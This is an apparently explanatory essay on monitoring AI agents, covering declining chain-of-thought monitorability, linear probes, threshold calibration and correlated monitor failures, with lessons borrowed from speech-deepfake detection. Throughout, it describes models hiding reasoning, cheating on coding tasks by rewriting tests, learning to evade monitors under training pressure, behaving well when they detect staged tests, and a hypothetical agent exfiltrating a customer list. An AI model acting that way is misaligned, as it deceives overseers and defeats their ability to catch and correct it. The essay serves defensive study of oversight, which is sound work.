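In our example, the plan needed ten trips through the layers because each trip allowed only 50 steps. A model that does more per trip needs to write less. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026) finds that models reason better without written steps when their initial training makes them better at predicting text. Some changes in architecture have the same effect. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) finds a strong correlation between a model's skill at predicting text and what it can do without written steps. This skill is one of the main things developers try to improve, so ordinary progress reduces how much of their reasoning models need to write down.

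GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, may be an example. Forkast reports that it uses recurrent depth, running information through the same layers repeatedly before writing a token. With four runs per token, our 500-step plan would need three trips instead of ten. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) discusses models that go further and carry out reasoning steps as lists of numbers instead of words. It is still unclear how much a monitor loses with such models.

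OpenAI acknowledges that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company's technical report, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, found significantly lower monitorability at most output lengths. According to Gizmodo, the report also describes a test in which just telling Astra about a monitor could make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately. OpenAI now monitors all of Astra's tool use by outside customers, which takes significant computing power.

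Astra is also much better at controlling what it writes. Forkast puts its controllability at 60.9%, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The reassuring results from March therefore held for about six months. Part of the explanation for those results is now doubtful too. OpenAI reported in March that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outcomes, had cut one small model's control over its reasoning more than tenfold, but Pachocki and colleagues found that it can also increase that control, as can training on text written by other models.

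A model that can hide its reasoning won't necessarily do so. Anwar and colleagues cite Google DeepMind's finding that Gemini 4 Argon generally writes out its reasoning but can suppress information when told to. A monitor would then depend on the model's habits, which developers can change through training, even by mistake. OpenAI accidentally graded some of its models' written reasoning during training and examined whether this had damaged monitorability. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis.

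Researchers and developers disagree about how alarming Astra is. TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) quotes Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who found it extremely concerning that the model seems to solve hard competition mathematics without writing out its reasoning. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that confused reporting could start a "race into unmonitorability". Staff from both organizations had coauthored Korbak and colleagues' paper, which asked developers to measure and publish monitorability. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports a wider decline, with many of the properties behind monitorability weakening in the models that the AI Security Institute tests before release, some of them faster than expected.

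### Training models to show their reasoning

Developers may be able to restore some of what they have lost. Anwar and colleagues reward a model when its written reasoning makes its output easier to predict. For each prompt, the model makes several attempts. The reward for one attempt is

(1 / length of output) × [log P(output | its own reasoning) − log (average P(output | each attempt's reasoning))]

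If a one-token answer has a probability of 0.8 given its own reasoning and close to zero given the reasoning from three other attempts, the average across all four is about 0.2, and the reward is log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4. If the answer is equally likely whichever reasoning comes before it, the reward is zero. The method concentrates on the least informative reasoning and penalizes changes in what a given piece of reasoning leads to, which discourages private codes. Because it uses no monitor, it gives the model no particular one to evade.

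They applied it to the model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. For comparison, they trained another copy simply to write more.

| Model | Solutions that cheat | Cheating caught by the monitor | Other solutions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 86.3% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Trained to write more | 64.4% | 3.9% | 3.0% |
| Trained to write informative reasoning | 26.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

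The monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining cheating. The share of all solutions with undetected cheating fell from about 85% to 17%, mostly because the model cheated less. Even at the old detection rate, it would have fallen to 26%. Anwar and colleagues say further work is needed to show whether these gains survive continued training and deliberate evasion, especially as models get better at silent reasoning.

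### Probes and classifiers trained on misconduct

A monitor can also look inside the model. As a model works, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

Developers train a probe's weights on labeled examples, such as honest and deceptive answers. In our example, the model has to represent the customer list and the outside address somewhere in its activations to send the list to that address, but not necessarily in a form that a particular probe can read.

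Anwar and colleagues compared a probe with a language model that read the written reasoning. Both had to predict from part of the reasoning whether the final response to a harmful request would be unsafe. The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on safe responses and the accuracy on unsafe ones. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Benchmark | Text monitor | Probe | Text monitor, after training for monitorability | Probe, after the same training |
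|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 63.8% | 71.4% | 74.6% | 80.2% |
| StrongREJECT | 68.1% | 74.1% | 73.4% | 77.1% |
| SORRY-Bench | 64.5% | 68.5% | 69.8% | 73.6% |

The probe did better every time, by about four to eight percentage points. Part of its lead may come from training on labeled examples of this kind of misbehavior. Even at its best, it misjudged about a fifth of the responses in each class, on average.

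Probes might help most where a model's written reasoning is uninformative. In Baherwani and colleagues' experiments with meaningless filler, a probe could often recover the correct answer from the model's activations over the filler, even though a reader would have learned nothing from the text. This doesn't prove that the model used that information.

Although probes have access to the model's internal workings, they resemble artifact detectors more than the vocal-tract range check. A probe can learn any difference between the two classes of training examples. If all the deceptive examples involve role-play, it may learn to recognize role-play instead of deception. Researchers are still trying to make deception probes work in new settings, the subject of *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026). A developer could borrow a test from the work on heartbeats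 in fake videos and run the probe where there is nothing to detect. If the probe responds as strongly to an authorized backup of the customer list as to the theft, it has learned to detect copying rather than theft.

The *AutoMonitor-Bench* results suggest that classifiers that judge an agent's actions have the same weakness when they learn from examples of misconduct. *Authorization Architectures* describes another option, which is to learn what an agent normally does and flag unusual sequences of tool calls or unusual use of data. This is closer to one-class training on genuine speech and needs no examples of theft. It would probably flag a sudden transfer of two gigabytes, but also the first authorized backup. A new model that works differently could set off constant false alarms.

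Improvements in models affect probes less predictably than they affect written reasoning. A model that doesn't write out its reasoning still has activations for a probe to measure. But a new model may represent deception differently from the old one, so developers would have to retrain and retest the probe after each major update. Probes also require access to the activations, which a company that rents a model over the internet usually doesn't have.

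## Testing and combining monitors for AI agents

A classifier that has learned to detect copying will score well on any test where every theft involves copying and no harmless task does. Developers need tests that expose shortcuts like this. The ASVspoof organizers have refined such tests since 2015, and researchers have begun to apply similar ones to monitors for AI agents. For these monitors, a miss is misconduct that goes unflagged, and a false alarm is a harmless action that gets flagged. The challenge papers use the two terms the other way around.

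### Holding out whole kinds of attack

Suppose the company in our example has collected 1,000 cases of agents stealing data by five methods, such as emailing a file or hiding it in a web address. If it sets aside a random 200 for testing, all five methods will appear in both training and testing, so the result will show only how well the monitor detects methods it was trained on. The company would learn more by training the monitor on four methods, testing it on the fifth, and repeating this until each method has been left out once. *From Scores to Evidence* (2026) does this for speech, using eight families of synthesizer. The paper uses a model to combine several measurements into a final score, and tests that model on each family's fakes after training it on the other seven.

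Leaving a method out of training doesn't help much if all the examples come from one source. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) trained linear probes to detect malicious prompts, using 18 datasets and four language models. The AUC was 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points higher with the usual random split than when a whole dataset was left out of training. Some of the datasets contained harmless prompts and others attacks, so recognizing the dataset could reveal the label. A classifier trained to identify the dataset was right 96.6% of the time. Common remedies, such as giving some examples more weight, didn't close the gap.

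Monitors for hijacked agents have a similar weakness. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) found that when agents used tools absent from training, most of the remaining signal was the length of the text the tools returned. This length cue resembles the silence cue in ASVspoof 2019. A monitor that relies on it would flag an honest agent for reading a long document.

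The harmless examples need to come from new sources too, since unfamiliar genuine speech caused most of the errors in the 2021 deepfake task. Wang and colleagues see some value in training on uniform genuine speech, because a detector is then more likely to learn traces of synthesis than differences between microphones, but they recommend varied sources for testing. A company could likewise test its monitor on work that a different model did for another department.

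Even a good test becomes less useful if developers check their results on it too often. In ASVspoof 5, teams could submit up to four sets of scores a day during a practice phase and see their results on part of the evaluation data. In the final phase, Wang and colleagues allowed one submission, which they scored on the full set. A company that adjusts its monitor after every test should likewise hold back some attacks for a single final trial.

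### Fixing the threshold before the test

A working monitor needs a threshold set in advance, and the ASVspoof 5 results show how much this can matter. These are the three leading entries in the open condition.

| System | EER | minDCF, best threshold in hindsight | actDCF, threshold fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| T45 | 2.59% | 0.075 | 1.000 |
| T36 | 3.41% | 0.094 | 1.000 |
| T27 | 3.42% | 0.094 | 0.138 |

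T45 won the challenge, but at the fixed threshold it was no better than having no detector. It accepted every recording because its scores ran from 0 to 1 and the threshold was −0.64. This problem was common among the 34 entries in the open condition, 15 of which had an actual cost of 1 or more.

T45's scores weren't calibrated. A calibrated score can be taken at face value: if a detector reports a log-likelihood ratio of 3, recordings with that score really are e³, or about 20, times as common among genuine speech as among fakes. T45's scores looked like probabilities. Wang and colleagues converted them with the logit function, which turns a probability y into

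log(y / (1 − y))

A probability of 0.9 becomes 2.2, and 0.1 becomes −2.2. The threshold of −0.64 corresponds to a probability of about 0.34, so the detector rejects recordings below that and accepts the rest. This conversion greatly reduced T45's cost. Strictly, it gives a likelihood ratio only if genuine and fake examples had equal weight in training. Otherwise the developer also has to subtract the logarithm of the ratio of the genuine weight to the fake weight.

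T27's team used a more general method, logistic regression, which multiplies every score by one number and adds another. The developer chooses both numbers using labeled examples. Neither repair changes how the recordings rank by score, so neither can improve the EER or the minDCF.

A detection threshold calibrated on one dataset may not work on another. In *When EER Hides Deployment Failure*, Zhou and Wang (2026) tested a detector on newer data using the threshold that had given it an EER of 0.21% on ASVspoof 2019.

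| Test data | EER | Genuine speech rejected at the old threshold | Fakes accepted at the old threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-the-Wild | 11.2% | 78.7% | 0.3% |
| ASVspoof 2021, deepfake | 7.9% | 33.9% | 0.2% |

The detector would have rejected nearly four out of five real speakers at its old threshold, because the scores of genuine speech had fallen below it. It still ranked most genuine recordings above most fakes, so its EER was 11.2%, which suggests a mediocre but usable detector.

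An operator with labeled recordings from the new source could choose a new threshold. Zhou and Wang tried several repairs that need no labels. The most successful treated the highest-scoring quarter of the new recordings as genuine and the lowest-scoring quarter as fake, then fitted a boundary between them. On In-the-Wild, this reduced the share of genuine speech rejected to 47.3%. But on the 2021 data, where 96% of the recordings were fake, both quarters were mostly fakes, and the repaired detector accepted everything. Misconduct by AI agents is presumably rare, so if an AI monitor were repaired this way, both quarters would be almost entirely harmless and the boundary would fall in the middle of ordinary behavior.

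A monitor's operator can also reset the threshold so that the monitor flags the same share of activity as before. *What Standard Evaluations Hide* tested this on 200 unlabeled agent runs from each new domain. At its old threshold, one simple classifier had flagged 50–72% of harmless runs in the new domains, compared with 12–32% in familiar conditions. Resetting the threshold lowered the rate in the new domains to 22–31%. But when the calculation assumed that 2% of runs were attacks, a different detector caught only 12–27% of them after the same reset. The operator therefore has to test the monitor on attacks again, because its detection rate can change even when it flags the same share of activity.

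A single threshold can also produce an acceptable false-alarm rate overall but too many false alarms for a particular group. *When Stillness Looks Fake* (2026) reset the thresholds of 16 face-deepfake detectors so that each flagged about 5% of real footage. People who weren't speaking still set off more false alarms than people who were, for all 16 detectors on one collection and for 15 on each of two others, though some of the differences could be due to chance. Similarly, an AI monitor with an acceptable overall rate might falsely flag a backup agent every night but never flag a writing assistant. Reporting false alarms separately for each kind of task would reveal this.

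### What rare misconduct does to the alarms

In the follow-up tests, T27 had an equal error rate (EER) of 3.3% on recordings from ASVspoof 5 and much higher EERs on the other collections. Suppose an AI monitor had error rates of 3.3%, and one agent action in 10,000 were misconduct. A million actions would then include 100 cases of misconduct.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bad actions | 97 | 3 |
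| 999,900 harmless actions | 32,997 | 966,903 |

The monitor catches nearly all the misconduct, but only about one alarm in 340 is real. In general, if π is the share of actions that are bad, D the share of those that the monitor catches and F the share of harmless actions it flags, then

share of alarms that are real = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F)

At the 5% rate of fakes that the ASVspoof 5 organizers assumed, about 61% of the same monitor's alarms would be correct. Such a percentage means little without the rate of misconduct, because it changes with that rate even when the monitor stays the same.

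If a reviewer needs five minutes per alarm, checking the alarms from a million actions takes about 2,760 hours, or more than 28 hours for each real case. Reviewers who have dismissed 300 alarms in a row may also dismiss the next one too quickly. For half the alarms to be real, the monitor could flag only about one harmless action in 10,000, instead of one in 30. Raising the alarm threshold that far would also let more misconduct through, and an EER doesn't show how much more. Developers should therefore report the detection rate at a false alarm rate that the reviewers can handle.

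Showing with 95% confidence that a monitor's false-alarm rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 independent harmless examples without a single false alarm. In general, zero false alarms on n such examples shows only that the true rate is below about 3/n. The ASVspoof 5 evaluation set had 138,688 genuine recordings, which is enough. The follow-up tests on other collections used 3,000 each, too few to show a rate below about one in 1,000.

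Monitors already in use seem to raise alarms very rarely. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes a system that reviews sessions after they end and passes suspicious ones to people. The system raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts in tens of millions of runs, and none at the highest level. That is fewer than one alert per 10,000 runs, few enough for reviewers to manage. The alert count can't show how much misconduct the system missed.

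A second monitor could check the alarms before people see them. If it also had error rates of 3.3% and its errors were independent of the first monitor's, about one in 13 of the remaining alarms would be real. But if the two monitors' errors had a correlation of 0.5, only one in 180 would be real, because the second monitor would repeat many of the first one's mistakes.

### Monitors that fail together

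Correlation does the same damage to misses. Suppose two monitors each miss a share m of the thefts, and the company investigates if either one raises an alarm. A theft gets through only if both miss it. If the correlation between their misses is ρ, this happens with probability

m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

If two monitors each miss 10% of thefts and their misses are independent, both miss 1% of thefts. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both miss 5.5% (0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09). The second monitor then catches only 45% of the thefts that the first one misses, instead of 90%. Reviewers also have to check the second monitor's false alarms.

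The company can measure how often the two monitors miss the same attacks by running both on the same held-out set. If each monitor misses 20 of 200 staged thefts and their errors are independent, both should miss the same theft about twice. Eleven joint misses would mean their errors have a correlation of 0.5.

Wang and colleagues found that the leading speech detectors have become similar in design, so they are probably less independent than their number suggests. The five best open-condition entries all used wav2vec 2.0 or WavLM. Each was an ensemble of two to six detectors, but in most of the ensembles every detector processed audio through the same pretrained model. If that model discards a trace, no classifier that uses its output can recover it. The organizers didn't publish how often the leading systems missed the same fakes, so the size of the problem is unknown.

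Language models used as judges share many errors even when different companies built them. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. The number of independent votes that k judges are worth is

k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

With this correlation, nine judges are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges. Even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, while independent judges would be expected to all fail on fewer than one. The majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. These were language puzzles with debatable answers, so monitors looking for theft might do better. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025)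 found that more accurate models tend to have more strongly correlated errors, which suggests that better models alone won't solve the problem.

Choosing monitors to combine by how much they disagree is a poor strategy. Jha (2026), in *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity*, found that weak monitors of sabotaged code disagreed largely because each made its own random errors, and that mixing model families brought no measurable gain. Several weak measurements combined may also perform worse than one strong detector. In *From Scores to Evidence*, a score that combined a small network's output with other measurements had an equal error rate (EER) of 8.43%, compared with 6.71% for a separate WavLM detector on the same recordings. However, developers can still see the component scores behind the combined score, which helps them work out why it failed.

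Giving monitors different evidence looks more promising. If three monitors check a payment by reading the same forged invoice, the forgery can fool all of them. If one reads the invoice, another the company's own supplier records and a third the supplier's website, the forgery can fool only the first. Zanolini (2026) tested this in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* with twelve small language models, each reading one of three sources. Every reliable way of getting a fraud approved worked through one source and fooled only the models that read it.

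Zanolini therefore required approval from monitors reading at least two sources, however many monitors voted. This rule was as safe as the best rule that counted votes, but it blocked only 0.9% of correct payments instead of 7.4%. However, one planted note made so many models refuse a correct payment that the remaining approvals all came from one source, so the rule blocked it. Adding a simple program that text couldn't influence, which compared the payment's fields, solved this for the attacks Zanolini measured.

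For the customer list, one monitor would check the database's records, another the network traffic and a third the agent's written reasoning. Three models reading the same transcript would add much less. The payment experiment worked because independent records could confirm each fact, but some misconduct, such as slightly biased advice, leaves no such record.

### Training against the monitor

Developers can be tempted to use a good monitor in training, by penalizing the model whenever the monitor raises an alarm. Suppose a model cheats on 20 of 100 tasks and the monitor catches 18 of those cases. After training with the penalty, the alarms stop. The model may now cheat only on the two tasks where the monitor missed it before, or it may still cheat on all 20 and have learned to hide it. The developer can no longer use the monitor to tell which has happened, because it raises no alarms in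 either case.

Experiments have produced a mixture of the two. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks and often wrote out its plan in its reasoning. When the team penalized reasoning that a monitor flagged, the model cheated less, but the monitor missed almost all the cheating that remained. The monitor could read only the reasoning. One that could also read the code might have detected the model rewriting a test so that it always passed. OpenAI advised developers against putting strong pressure of this kind on a model's reasoning.

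Later work suggests that avoiding such penalties isn't enough to keep a monitor accurate. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), the monitor's accuracy dropped sharply on two of three sets of tasks even though the model's reward depended only on the task. Adding a reward for passing the monitor lowered accuracy further on all three.

The pressure can also be accidental. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that such incidents can mislead developers about how well a model behaves. They might believe that bad behavior was unintentional because the model's reasoning no longer showed the intent. If they then use that model's reasoning to start training its successor, the successor could inherit the habit of leaving intent out of its reasoning.

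A developer who wants to train with a monitor therefore needs a second one that is kept out of training. The second monitor should rely on different evidence, because a model that learns to evade one monitor may also evade similar ones. The Malafide filters, for example, transferred between speech detectors. Choosing the version of a model that sets off the fewest alarms also favors models that evade the monitor, though less strongly than training does, so the second monitor should not be used for that choice either.

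### Watching for drift after deployment

A monitor that passed every test can still get worse as the agents it watches change, as the drop in monitorability with GPT-6 Astra showed. Developers therefore need to repeat the same tests on each new model. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of OpenAI's test datasets and the code for its main measure, so outsiders can follow the trend too.

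Between tests, the alarm rate (the share of actions that set off alarms) is the easiest thing to track because it requires no labels. Since nearly all actions are harmless, it is almost the same as the false alarm rate. A sudden rise after a model update probably means that the threshold no longer suits the model. A fall is harder to interpret, because the new model may behave better or may be harder to monitor.

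Random checks of unflagged actions reveal very little about what the monitor misses. In the example with one bad action in 10,000, only about three of the 967,000 unflagged actions are bad. A reviewer who checked 10,000 unflagged actions at random would have about a 3% chance of finding one. Staged attacks are far more efficient. The company could have an agent try to copy a decoy customer list 100 times each month. A drop from 97 caught attempts in March to 80 in April would show that something had gone wrong.

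Staged attacks cover only misconduct that somebody has thought of. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using a reasoning model to search users' responses for signs of other failures, since a complaint or correction can reveal a mistake that no test anticipated. This works best for failures that people can see, because a user who never learns of a theft won't complain about it. Limited internal use can reveal other failures. After pausing its long-running model, OpenAI turned the failures it had seen into new evaluations, much as the ASVspoof organizers built later challenges around earlier weaknesses.

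### Where the voice evidence runs out

A fake recording is the same whether it is used in a test or a fraud, so a detector's result on it doesn't depend on whether anyone is testing. But an AI agent might recognize that an opportunity to steal is staged, and behave well until a real one comes. The ASVspoof results don't show how to correct for this.

The challenges also score each recording separately, usually after a few seconds of speech. An agent could spread a theft over weeks in steps that each look harmless. Combining weak evidence over weeks is a different problem, and the speech results include no tested method for it.

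OpenAI's monitor for its coding agents is itself a language model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, according to IT Brief UK. If a monitor and an agent came from similar training, they might share a blind spot, or the monitor might fail to report what it detected. The correlation between two speech detectors is some evidence about shared blind spots, but it can't show whether a monitor would withhold a report, because speech detectors have no incentive to do so.

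The challenges don't indicate how common serious misconduct by AI agents is. If it were one action in a million instead of one in 10,000, a monitor with a 3.3% error rate would raise about 34,000 false alarms for every correct one.
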